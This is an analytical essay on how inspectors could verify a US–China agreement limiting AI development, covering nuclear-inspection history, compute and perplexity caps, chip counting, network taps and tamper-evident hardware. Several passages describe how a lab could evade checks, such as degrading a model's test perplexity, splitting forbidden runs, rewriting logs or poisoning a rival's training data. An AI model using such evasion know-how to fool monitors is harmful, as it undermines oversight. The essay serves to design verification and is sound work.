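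According to Disarmament Diplomacy's *China Nuclear Spying Allegations* (1999), the committee said China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons. It also alleged that scientific exchanges had given China a way to collect nuclear secrets. China called the allegations groundless and said it had developed the technology itself.

In *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, Marco Di Capua replied that elaborate controls had been in place from the start to protect American secrets, and that the programme's benefits for national security were only beginning when the allegations led to its suspension. His account deserves some caution because he was familiar with the programme and wanted to defend it. But the dates support part of his argument. The best-known evidence of theft was a Chinese document from 1988 with information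 about the W88, an American submarine missile warhead. China had that information at least six years before the exchange began.

Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999), in *The Cox Committee Report*, criticised the committee's use of evidence more broadly. Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist, disputed the committee's claims about stolen nuclear weapons information. He argued that knowing some facts about a warhead is very different from being able to build one, and that the committee had not shown how much the information had helped China.

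In April 1999, American intelligence agencies concluded, more cautiously than the committee, that espionage had probably helped China develop nuclear weapons faster. They did not know whether China had obtained any blueprints, and could not tell how much spying, published research, conversations with foreign scientists and China's own work had each contributed. Their assessment supports the claim that China spied, but not that the laboratory exchange was an important source.

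Two criminal cases from the period also provide little evidence about the exchange. Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist and US citizen, spent about nine months in jail before pleading guilty in 2000 to one count of illegally keeping defence information. Prosecutors never proved that he had given secrets to China. Peter Lee, an American physicist, admitted in 1997 to revealing classified research to Chinese scientists in Beijing, but he had done so in 1985.

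Relations were already poor when the Cox Report appeared. American aircraft had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade less than three weeks earlier, which Washington said was a mistake, and China had suspended arms control talks. The two countries later resumed cooperation on civilian nuclear security and opened a training centre near Beijing in 2016. But their weapons laboratories did not rebuild the close exchange of the 1990s, and US law now normally bars Chinese citizens from the American laboratories.

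### Protection against spies and against cheating

These cases point to two ways inspection can fail. An inspecting party can use it to spy, or a host can invoke secrecy to hide a violation. Both happened in Iraq, where some measures against one made the other easier.

The Security Council tried to make UNMOVIC more independent of governments. UNSCOM had borrowed many of its inspectors from governments, which often went on paying them. UNMOVIC's inspectors were UN employees, paid from Iraqi oil revenue. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, accepted intelligence from governments but insisted that his staff give none in return. These changes reduced the opportunities for spying, though an inspector could still secretly report to their own government. They also made it harder to borrow specialists from countries with weapons programmes, who knew best what to look for.

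New rules for staff would not have exposed the devices in UNSCOM's relay equipment. UN property is legally immune from search, so Iraq had no right to take that equipment apart, and UNSCOM's leaders depended on the Americans who maintained it. Later US–Russian agreements protect better against this kind of spying because they let the host examine the inspectors' instruments. If an international body sends the inspectors, it also needs its own engineers to check equipment that a member state supplies.

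Measures to protect Iraq's secrets sometimes helped it hide evidence. In 1996 UNSCOM agreed that only a few inspectors would at first enter sites that Iraq called sensitive, and that nobody should move anything while inspectors waited to enter. Iraqis broke the rule against moving anything at one of these sites in September 1997, when inspectors outside filmed them moving files, burning papers and emptying ash into a river.

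Inspectors did better when they could find evidence that the host did not control. Foreign suppliers' records showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth media, the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. UNSCOM used these records to challenge Iraq's denials before Iraq admitted to the biological weapons programme. Relying on this kind of evidence also protects the host's legitimate secrets, because inspectors can collect much of it without entering a sensitive building.

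The US–China exchange was weak in a different way. It had controls, mainly to stop secrets from leaking, but the American government had never made a definite assessment of the programme's risks and benefits. When the committee accused the laboratories, their defenders had no independent findings to cite in response. Regular reviews by cleared officials outside the laboratories might have found real leaks earlier or made unfounded accusations less persuasive, though they could not have proved that no scientist had ever disclosed too much.

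Mutual inspection would add a deterrent that did not exist in Iraq. Iraqi inspectors would never visit American military sites, so the United States did not risk losing any access of its own when it hid listening devices in UN equipment. Under an agreement between equals, a country caught doing the same could lose its right to inspect the other side, and would have to expect similar devices in the equipment foreign inspectors brought to its own sites.

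## What inspectors would need to see in an AI lab, and what it would reveal

An inspector checking whether a lab is complying with a treaty will almost always learn other things about the lab, some of which may help the inspector's own government. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls this the transparency–security trade-off. How severe it is depends on how sensitive the information is, how much the evidence reveals beyond the answer to the inspector's question, and how much the other side's spies already know.

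Verifying compliance usually puts other secrets at risk. This trade-off disappears if a test reveals only whether the host has complied, as the centrifuge plant monitor with three possible messages came close to doing, or if spies have already collected everything an inspector might pick up by accident. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification system, partly because inspectors would have had to collect information about civilian biotechnology companies, including trade secrets. Inspectors at an AI lab would have a similar problem, because the same research can produce both commercial and military products.

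Harack and colleagues also point out that it is much easier to prove that something exists than that it doesn't. A state can prove that it has a powerful model by demonstrating it, but it may have to open many rooms and files to prove that it has no such model.

Suppose the United States and China agreed to four rules, each requiring proof that something has not happened. The table compares the access inspectors would need against the draft SL5 standard and ordinary SCIF practice.

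| Claim to check | Access required | Rule it would break | What else inspectors might learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training run exceeds a cap on computing power | Chip counts, power readings and records of each large job | Ban on outside electronics, if inspectors bring their own meters | How efficiently the lab uses its chips |
| There is no undeclared data centre | Chip makers' sales records, satellite images and visits to suspicious buildings | Entry only for people on the access list, if the building is classified | Where the host keeps its military computers |
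| AI systems are not doing AI research on their own | Logs of what AI agents do, code, internal messages and interviews | Need-to-know limits, and the duty to hide secret work from uncleared visitors | The lab's training methods |
| No model exceeds a cap on capability | Tests on the lab's best models, using material the lab has not seen | Ban on running unapproved code in the enclaves that hold the weights | How far ahead the lab is |

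### A cap on training compute

Inspectors could estimate the computing power used in a training run by multiplying four numbers:

operations = chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed actually used × seconds

Suppose a lab trains a model for 90 days on 100,000 chips, each of which can perform 10^15 operations per second. At full speed, the chips would perform about 7.8 × 10^26 operations. Real training runs waste much of this capacity because chips spend time waiting for data. If the lab used 40 per cent of its capacity, the total would be about 3.1 × 10^26 operations.

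If the cap were 3 × 10^26, inspectors who knew only the dates and the number of chips could not tell whether the lab had broken it. The total would be 2.3 × 10^26 if the lab used 30 per cent of the chips' capacity and 3.9 × 10^26 if it used 50 per cent. The true share is a commercial secret because it shows how good the lab's engineers are. Negotiators could avoid needing this figure by capping chip-days instead. This run used nine million chip-days, however efficiently the chips ran, and inspectors could check that number without seeing any code.

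Inspectors would need to know which chips were training models and which were answering customers' questions. Harack and colleagues note that jobs are very difficult to classify reliably from hardware-use data, even when nobody is trying to hide anything. Inspectors would therefore want the lab's own records of each job and a way to verify them.

A lab could also split a forbidden run into many small jobs. If it used 1,000 jobs and inspectors examined a random 1 per cent of all small jobs, the chance that they would examine none of the 1,000 would be about 1 in 23,000. But inspectors would also have to recognise a job as part of the forbidden run, which might require reading the code.

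*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors could then leave university laboratories and small companies alone. This threshold would have to fall if better methods let developers train dangerous models on fewer chips.

### An undeclared data centre

Baker and colleagues divide the search for undeclared computing into two tasks. Inspectors must account for all the work done in known data centres, and they must establish that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large collection of chips scattered across many places.

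Much of the evidence for the second task lies outside the labs, in sales records, electricity use and satellite images. Inspectors can check it without learning any training methods. However, armed forces that depend on AI chips will not want a rival to know where all the chips are, since the rival might attack those places in a war.

Visits to suspicious buildings could expose secrets unrelated to the treaty. A windowless building that uses a lot of electricity might house an illegal training run or an intelligence agency's codebreaking. The host would want to keep inspectors out in either case.

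### A ban on automated AI research

A treaty might forbid AI systems from designing their successors without human control. To check compliance, inspectors would need to know what the lab's AI agents were working on. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three relevant measures: how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power among uses.

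Some rules would be fairly easy to check. If the treaty said that only a person could start a large training run, inspectors could look up who had started each one. It would be much harder to decide whether an AI agent was doing forbidden research. An agent that spends a week testing ways to make training more stable might be improving the next model or fixing a fault in the current one. To tell the difference, an inspector would have to see what the agent had tried and whether it had worked, which is information a lab wants to keep secret.

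The nearest real example is a friendly inspection by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

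This arrangement protected Anthropic's methods from readers, but not from METR's staff. Readers could accept METR's conclusions if they trusted METR. The Chinese government would have no particular reason to trust METR, and would want its own inspectors to see the redacted evidence. No one could then make those inspectors forget what they had seen.

Full access might not settle the matter either. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. If cooperative experts with good access could not agree on a precise answer, rival governments could easily spend months arguing over a limit such as "AI may do no more than half of the research".

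Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would check safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures like these. An evaluator from a rival state would need much the same access to check the ban.

### A cap on capability

Computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so a treaty might limit capability directly. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei called in September for companies to slow down together, but that nobody had said how to measure their speed. In November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text.

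Developers first train a language model to guess the next token, which is a word or part of a word. They call this stage pretraining. To measure perplexity, they give the model text that it has not seen and record the probability *p* that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For a text of *N* tokens:

loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. This is a perplexity of 2.7, which means that on average the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76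 (a perplexity of 2.1). Pachocki expected more transformative capabilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68 (a perplexity of about 2.0), but did not know what they would be.

Under the proposal, labs would agree not to cross a limit until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, and would then set another limit. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be (Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026)). A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, also called for agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026)).

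#### What the number reveals and misses

Perplexity looks well suited to inspection because the result is a single number. A loss between 0.60 and 1.00, rounded to two decimal places, has 41 possible values, so inspectors would learn at most 5.4 bits from it. Those few bits could still be valuable. Pachocki admitted that publishing OpenAI's scores gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood. Inspectors would learn less if they were told only whether a model was above or below the limit.

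Inspectors would also need a text to test the model on. OpenAI uses its own internal source code, which it keeps out of the training data. A Chinese inspector would have to see that code to check the score, or else trust OpenAI. In a reply on 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published his company's loss curve too. According to The Rupture Brief, he noted that each lab measures loss on its own code, so the two companies' figures are not comparable.

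Even a shared text would not make per-token scores comparable, because labs divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warned that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity. For example, one lab's model might divide a document into 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.80 per token. Another lab's model might predict the whole document equally well but divide it into 1,250 tokens, so its average loss would be 0.64. If the limit were 0.70, only the second lab would seem to have crossed it. Inspectors could solve this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters, and OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment was not hard.

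Cheating would be harder to deal with. A lab that wants to stay under a capability cap has a reason to make its model look worse than it is. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thought it would surely be easy to raise a model's perplexity while barely reducing the abilities that matter. A lab that knew the test text could train its model to predict that text badly. Inspectors should therefore bring a text the lab has never seen, chosen at the last moment. They would also need the job records to establish that the model in front of them was the lab's best one.

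The most serious objection is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Developers then improve the model through post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, or rewarding the model for successful answers. Kaplan's figures show how much difference this makes. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on a broader capability index. Kaplan warned that if labs could not improve pretraining, they would do more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

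Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the pretraining scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, although OpenAI released the models almost three years apart. A cap set just below GPT-4's loss would have done little to prevent the progress between them.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure the effect in reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, their capability scores rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best such models (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If the same were true of closed labs, a perplexity cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov was unsure that the result would hold for those labs, particularly if a cap led them to put all their effort into post-training.

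That might still be a useful slowdown, but a treaty meant to stop progress at a certain point would also need a rule on post-training. Choussat and Khoja suggest that inspectors could measure how much a model improves during post-training and look at which skills the training data are meant to teach. Inspectors would then see some of the lab's most valuable work, and the inspection would reveal more than a few bits of information.

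### How much an inspector could take away

The lab's bandwidth limits would not solve this problem. A thief would need about 185 days to copy a two-terabyte model over a weight enclave's one-megabit-per-second link. A description of a training method might take up only ten kilobytes, or roughly 1,700 words, and would pass through the same link in 0.08 seconds.

The lab could not fix this by slowing the link further. At one bit per second, an ordinary page of text would take nearly seven hours to send, which is too slow for anyone to work, yet the description would still get out in about 22 hours. The weights would take about 500,000 years, so bandwidth limits protect weights far better than they protect ideas.

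An inspector could also take the training method out of the building by memorising it, without using the link. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, or about 720 kilobytes, and would need to remember less than 2 per cent of that. The host can search the inspector's bag and read their notes, but giving them read-only access to the files doesn't stop them learning from what they read.

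AI researchers are best able to tell whether an agent is doing forbidden research, but they would also recognise a valuable discovery. A less knowledgeable inspector would learn fewer secrets but would find it harder to recognise a violation. The risk of exposing secrets depends much more on what the inspector is trying to find out than on how long the visit lasts. An inspector could spend a month counting chips without learning how the lab trains its models, but might learn it from an hour with the right research log.

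### Whole-lab inspection

Choussat and Khoja accept that inspectors would see many of a lab's secrets. Under their proposal, American and Chinese inspectors would have broad physical access to the other country's AI companies and read-only access to internal messages, work logs, code and records of how the companies use their chips. They would see about as much as a company's head of information security. The proposal does not list model weights among what inspectors could read, so a lab could perhaps withhold them.

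Choussat and Khoja argue that if both countries wanted an agreement, people could check compliance now, without waiting for new technology that can do it without revealing secrets. Harack and colleagues were less optimistic. They judged that states could not yet verify rules on the computations in data centres, but could after five years of serious work. The two groups disagree largely about secrecy. Harack and colleagues looked for methods that even armies and intelligence agencies would accept, whereas Choussat and Khoja think the labs have less to lose than they suppose.

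#### Inspectors can read existing logs

According to Choussat and Khoja, most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, and constantly save records of experiments and computing jobs. Inspectors could start by asking what the jobs that use the most computing power are for, then have AI agents search the rest of the records for possible violations. They could also question employees and examine the hardware.

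This part of the argument is somewhat stronger for an SL5 lab, because strict security requires even more monitoring. A lab that watches its staff and AI agents for signs of betrayal will have a detailed record of what they do.

But the lab also controls that record, so it could run forbidden work on a system the inspectors didn't know about, or delete entries before they saw them. If the inspectors used the lab's AI agents to search the files, they would have to trust those agents too. Inspectors would do better to check the logs against evidence that is harder to fake, such as how much electricity the chips used. If a data centre used enough power to run 100,000 chips and the logs showed only 60,000 in use, the lab would have to explain the difference.

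Interviews and whistleblowers could help, and Baker and colleagues note that neither needs new technology. Their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal those people are and how well they lie. If 50 employees know and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does so is about 64 per cent. Dividing the lab's work into compartments, which SL5 security encourages, would hinder spies but also make a violation easier to hide. If only ten employees knew, the chance of a report would fall to about 18 per cent.

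For reasons like these, Harack and colleagues advise against basing an agreement solely on checks that depend on people. They see such checks as a useful second line of evidence that governments could set up fairly quickly.

#### Secrets leak anyway

Choussat and Khoja say mutual inspection would not change much, because states can already steal the labs' secrets. Researchers change jobs, publish papers and discuss discoveries on their company's messaging system. Even if the labs stopped all of that, a foreign state could still bribe or threaten employees, break into networks or plant spyware in hardware.

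This argument is fairly convincing for the labs as they are now, since OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly at least two levels short of SL5. But inspections would reveal nothing new only if spies already knew everything. Harack and colleagues doubt that even very capable intelligence operations can give a state reliable and continuing access to details of all the computing in a rival's data centres. An inspector could read every team's current notes, which may be more complete and up to date than what a spy can get.

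The premise becomes much weaker if a lab reaches SL5. If *s* is the share of a lab's valuable methods that the other country already steals, and *v* is the share of the rest that its inspectors would learn, the additional loss from inspection is:

additional loss = (1 − *s*) × *v*

If spies stole 80 per cent of a poorly protected lab's methods and inspectors learned half of the rest, inspection would expose another 10 per cent. If SL5 security reduced the theft to 20 per cent, the same inspection would expose another 40 per cent. These figures are illustrative, but the additional loss from inspection will rise as security improves if the inspectors' access stays the same.

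Governments that want whole-lab inspection would therefore find it easiest to start before the labs become secure. A government that had just spent billions of dollars keeping out Chinese spies would be reluctant to give Chinese inspectors the code. SL5 would still be useful under an inspection agreement, because it would protect the weights from everyone and the methods from criminals and third countries.

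A slowdown would also reduce the immediate value of a stolen method, since neither side could use it in a forbidden training run while inspectors were watching. The theft would become dangerous if the agreement collapsed. Stein-Perlman warned that labs whose models were capped would keep discovering better methods, and that the slowdown would probably end suddenly if China stole those methods. Inspectors with access to the whole lab could make a collapse more damaging, because both countries would have had time to collect each other's discoveries.

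#### Chips can be counted

Inspecting every known lab does little good if a country has a secret one. Choussat and Khoja argue that only a few companies make advanced chips and that their factories are extremely hard to hide. Governments could require these companies to hand over detailed production and sales records, compare the totals with the chips in declared data centres, and use satellite images and electricity data to look for any that are missing.

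Counting chips is the strongest part of the proposal, and it exposes few of the labs' secrets. But the count has to be quite accurate, because an error of 3 per cent would be enough to hide a serious violation. Suppose the records show that a country received a million advanced chips, and inspectors find 970,000. The other 30,000 may be broken, smuggled abroad or hidden. If they are all in one secret data centre and work as efficiently as those in the earlier example, they could repeat its 90-day training run in 300 days.

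The owner might not need a secret data centre. Harack and colleagues cautiously assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites without losing much efficiency. They also note that the most powerful gaming chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, and negotiators might be tempted to leave them out of the count.

A country might have secret factories as well. The more money and skilled people it uses in its known factories, the less it has for hidden ones, so inspectors could estimate how large a secret programme might be. American inspectors would also need reliable records from Chinese chip makers such as Huawei. They would struggle to trust those records without visiting the factories, which have trade secrets of their own.

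### Sites that stay closed

Critics of whole-lab inspection object that inspectors would not be allowed into any site a government had classified. Security agencies would resist giving up an advantage in such an important technology, so each country could move its most advanced work to a classified site and show inspectors only the rest. They also doubt that counting chips would be enough, because it is hard to tell from outside whether a data centre is being used for research or to serve users.

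The history of nuclear inspections supports this objection, since both the United States and Russia kept many of their most sensitive sites closed. AI models already run on the Pentagon's classified networks, so the American military has something to protect. A treaty that depended on opening every such site would probably never take effect.

Defenders of the proposal reply that inspectors don't have to know what happens inside a closed site if they know how many chips it could contain. A treaty could give each country an allowance of chips for classified work. With an allowance of 5,000 chips, a country would need 1,800 days, or almost five years, to complete the training run that took 100,000 chips 90 days in the earlier example. Its armed forces could keep running finished models in secret, but would struggle to train a new one of that size.

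The allowance would have to shrink as methods improved. If the computing power needed for a given result kept halving every eight months, then after two years the same 5,000 chips could achieve that result in 225 days. Inspectors could not see whether methods were improving inside the site. Chip tracking is therefore a good way to detect a huge secret project but a poor way to detect an important discovery by a small team.

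If a country refused inspections or exceeded its allowance, the other country could try to force it to comply. Choussat and Khoja suggest export controls, sabotage of key chip suppliers, and cyberattacks that damage chips or poison training data. Other supporters point to uranium enrichment plants, which are also hard to hide. If a country turns inspectors away from an enrichment plant, the refusal counts against it, and it may face sanctions or even an attack on the plant.

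Governments have usually aimed this kind of coercion at countries without nuclear weapons, but the United States and China both have them and could retaliate. Refusing an inspection is also weak evidence of cheating, as Iraq's refusals in the late 1990s showed, so a government that attacked a data centre on suspicion might be punishing a violation that never happened.

The threats would also become less effective as security improved. Export controls slow the supply of new chips but don't affect those already installed. An SL5 lab would be designed to resist cyberattacks and detect tampering in its supply chain, so a country could run its secret project where it would be hardest to sabotage. Poisoned data might still get through, but secretly planting dangerous behaviour in a rival's most powerful model would defeat the purpose of a safety agreement.

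Choussat and Khoja acknowledge that everything depends on political will, but argue that the Cold War shows it can be found. They write that American and Russian inspectors visited each other's military bases for more than two decades and counted warheads by hand. The inspectors did this without learning how to build better warheads. Their inspections are therefore a good precedent for counting chips in a military data centre, but a much weaker one for reading the research logs of the people who use those chips.

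## Designing secure AI sites that foreign inspectors can check

A government can make an AI data centre much easier to inspect by planning for inspectors before it builds. The least intrusive measures need only a sensible site plan, while the most intrusive involve placing instruments approved by a rival next to the host's chips.

### Keeping AI chips away from other secrets

Suppose a government installs 20,000 AI chips in a hall on an air force base. A foreign inspector who comes to count them will pass the hangars on the way, so the base commander has a good reason, unrelated to AI, to refuse entry. The commander would have no say if the hall were on an ordinary industrial estate. Shared equipment causes similar problems. If the AI chips share a power supply with an intelligence agency's computers, a meter on that supply can't show how much electricity each used, and the agency will also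 object to the meter.

A site that is easy to inspect would contain AI chips and little else, and would have its own substation, network link and loading dock. Inspection is also easier if there are few such sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists centralising and tracking AI chips among the measures that governments need to start early. Thiergart was later the first author of the draft SL5 standard.

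Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed an agreement, led by the United States and China, to keep all AI chips in monitored buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think this could work even if every more sophisticated method failed, because someone could cut the power to a whole building from one point and inspectors could check that it stayed off. Their analysis leaves out law and sovereignty, which will probably cause most of the arguments. Gathering the chips in a few places also makes them easier to bomb or sabotage, so armed forces may want to spread them out.

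### Counting and measuring from outside

Inspectors can count the chips in a data hall without entering it. If every chip arrives through one loading dock, inspectors in a hut outside the fence can open each delivery, record the serial numbers and reseal the crates. Cameras cover the other doors, and broken chips leave by the same dock so the count stays accurate. From 1988 to 2001, American inspectors checked what left the gate of a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

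Inspectors who count chips learn how many the host has and of what type, but not what the chips are doing. If a building is already full of chips, someone also has to go in once for the first count, though the host could switch off the machines and cover anything sensitive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as possible today but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Cameras and seals would be needed between visits.

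An electricity meter outside the fence can show whether the host's declared chip count is plausible. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or one kilowatt per chip. If the host declares 20,000 H100s, the site should use about 20 megawatts. If it uses 60, the host may have 40,000 chips that it didn't declare. Inspectors would need to know the type of chip, since newer ones can do more calculations with the same electricity. They would also have to watch for fuel deliveries in case the host had its own generators.

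Very frequent power readings could reveal more than the host intended. Chips in a training run tend to pause together while they exchange results, so a reading every second might show how a lab organises its training. A daily total would hide this. It would also hide clues about whether the chips were training a model or serving customers, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could use power readings to tell the two apart if a state was trying to fool them.

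They are more hopeful about limiting the cables between chips. Inspectors would need to enter the hall to check the wiring, but they wouldn't need to see any code. The host would divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a slow link to everything else. Suppose the slow link carries one gigabit per second. A group that sends users 100,000 tokens a second, each wrapped in 200 bytes of formatting, would use about a sixth of that capacity. But to train a trillion-weight model together, the groups might have to exchange two terabytes after every step. Each exchange would take nearly four and a half hours, so a run of 100,000 steps would take about 50 years.

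This protection would weaken if engineers got better at training models over slow links. If they could make each update a thousand times smaller, the same exchanges would take less than three weeks in total.

### Instruments inside the secret area

To find out what the chips are doing, inspectors need evidence from inside the secret area. As with information barriers in nuclear inspections, the aim is to give them only a result that both sides have agreed to share.

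#### Network taps

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. Harack and colleagues had already suggested a similar "digital perimeter". It would work like this:

1. The device computes a hash of each message that passes, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the message.
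2. It sends only the hashes to the inspecting party. The host stores the messages themselves.
3. Later, the inspectors pick some of the hashes at random.
4. The host sends the matching messages to a separate secure facility. Computers there check them against the hashes and re-run the work that produced them, without showing the messages to the inspectors.

If the host had misreported one message in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on how much traffic there is.

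The host might try to smuggle data past the device by varying the timing of messages or using spare fields in their headers. The device therefore changes the timing and fills those fields with random numbers, which the two sides generate together so that neither can choose them. The host might also fear that the device is sending out more than hashes, so a glass splitter on the outgoing fibre gives it a copy of everything the inspectors receive, and each side needs to trust only its own processors.

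The inspectors would still learn roughly how much traffic the site had. They could also confirm a guess at a message's exact content by hashing the guess, unless the host had added a secret random number to the message before the device hashed it.

The tap is better at keeping the results of forbidden work inside a building than at stopping the work. That may be enough at a commercial data centre, because a secret model is of little use to a company that can't get its results out. But at an SL5 lab, the researchers may work on the same isolated network as the chips, and their results might never reach the outer fence. The taps would then have to go on the link between the weight enclave and the rest of the lab. Inspectors would also need some assurance that nobody was carrying drives out or using a hidden transmitter.

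Cankaya and colleagues have published a design for the device but have not produced a finished one. They expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

#### Re-running a sample of the work

To check a training run, the host could save copies of the model at regular intervals. Inspectors would choose one interval, and a computing cluster that both sides trust would repeat that part of the training to see whether the result matched the copy saved at the end of it. Chips can give slightly different answers to the same calculation, so the check has to allow small differences, and a dishonest host could try to hide something within them.

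Inspectors wouldn't have to account for every job. A site with 100,000 chips has 36.5 million chip-days available in a year. If a forbidden run needed nine million chip-days and inspectors could verify 90 per cent of the site's work, the remaining 3.65 million would not be enough. If they could verify only 70 per cent, almost 11 million would remain, which would be enough.

The inspectors might learn only that each sample passed, but the cluster would contain the lab's code, training data and weights. A flaw in it could expose everything the lab was trying to protect. Scher and Thiergart say such a trusted facility would be hard to achieve. An SL5 lab would probably insist on keeping it on its own site, which would give the host more chances to tamper with it.

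Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes two early testbeds. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-computation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is testing verification methods on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded team tries to defeat them, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures. Amodo is not a neutral source, since it develops these tools, but the use of an independent team of attackers is a good sign. Success on a rack would still leave a lot to prove at a site with 100,000 chips.

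#### Tamper-evident chips

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie consider putting the inspector's instrument, a "guarantee processor", in a sealed enclosure with each AI chip. The processor can certify what the chip has done or stop it from breaking agreed rules, and it disables the device if someone breaks into the enclosure.

Both countries would have to believe that the processor had no back door. They could examine an existing design or develop a new one together. If they didn't trust each other enough for that, each could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed. Each country could also make the enclosures that guard the other's chips, since it would have a strong incentive to make them hard to open. The host would take a larger risk than with a tap, because a hidden flaw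 might let a rival switch off the host's chips.

The factories would need inspectors too. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart about one finished device in a thousand. If someone had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. A country that wanted to break a limit on training would need many such devices, but one might be enough to steal a model. Inspectors would have a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a single compromised device.

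Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have installed anything like it at scale.

| Measure | What it can show | What it may reveal | Who must trust the hardware | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate AI sites | Nothing alone, but other readings become clearer | Where the chips are | Nobody | Possible now |
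| Chip counts, seals, cameras | Declared chips arrived and stayed | Number and type of chips | Both sides | Possible now |
| Power meters | Roughly how many chips could be running | How busy the site is | Both sides | Possible now |
| Slow links between groups of chips | The groups can't easily train a large model together | Layout of the hall | Mainly the inspectors | Needs small changes to existing equipment |
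| Network taps | The host hasn't altered its record of the traffic | Amount of traffic | Each side trusts its own parts | Design and early pilot |
| Re-running samples | Sampled work matches what the host declared | Potentially everything, if the cluster leaks | Both sides | Early pilot |
| Tamper-evident chips | Each chip followed agreed rules | Whatever a back door could reach | Both sides | In development |

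### Whether strong security helps inspectors

Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep a model's weights inside one data centre, so that inspectors can watch that data centre closely. If the weights are in only a few known places, inspectors have fewer places to check for secret use.

An SL5 lab would also be much easier to tap than an ordinary one. At one megabit per second, the link out of a weight enclave carries at most about four terabytes a year, which the host could store on a single drive. A 100-gigabit link, common at the edge of a commercial data centre, could carry 100,000 times as much. Because the enclave runs only signed code, the lab would already have a list of every program it had approved. The shielded walls would make a hidden radio less useful.

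These security measures protect the owner from other people, but in an inspection the owner may be the one cheating. The lab holds the keys that sign the code, so it could approve a forbidden training program under a harmless name. It also controls its own logs. The shielding that stops spies from picking up radio signals would also stop inspectors, and a lab with no outside cloud provider has no independent company whose records might contradict its own.

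Inspectors can reduce this problem by taking a hash of each record as soon as the lab creates it. Suppose a lab does forbidden work in March and the inspectors ask about it in June. If the lab has the only copy of its logs, it can rewrite the March entries, but the new version won't match the hashes the inspectors received in March. To deceive them, the lab would have to falsify the records as it created them, and the false records would have to match the results when the trusted cluster re-ran the work.

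Hashes can't reveal computation on chips that the logging system doesn't cover, so strong security helps inspectors most when they have independently counted the chips and checked the cables.

### What builders have to decide early

Inspectors can usually add a meter to the power line or a camera at the gate after a site has opened, but adding anything inside is harder. A SCIF's accreditation covers its particular walls, cables and equipment, so drilling a hole for a fibre or installing a foreign-made device would normally require another security review. At a private SL5 site, the company's security chief could approve the change, but might still have to interrupt work in the enclave while engineers made it.

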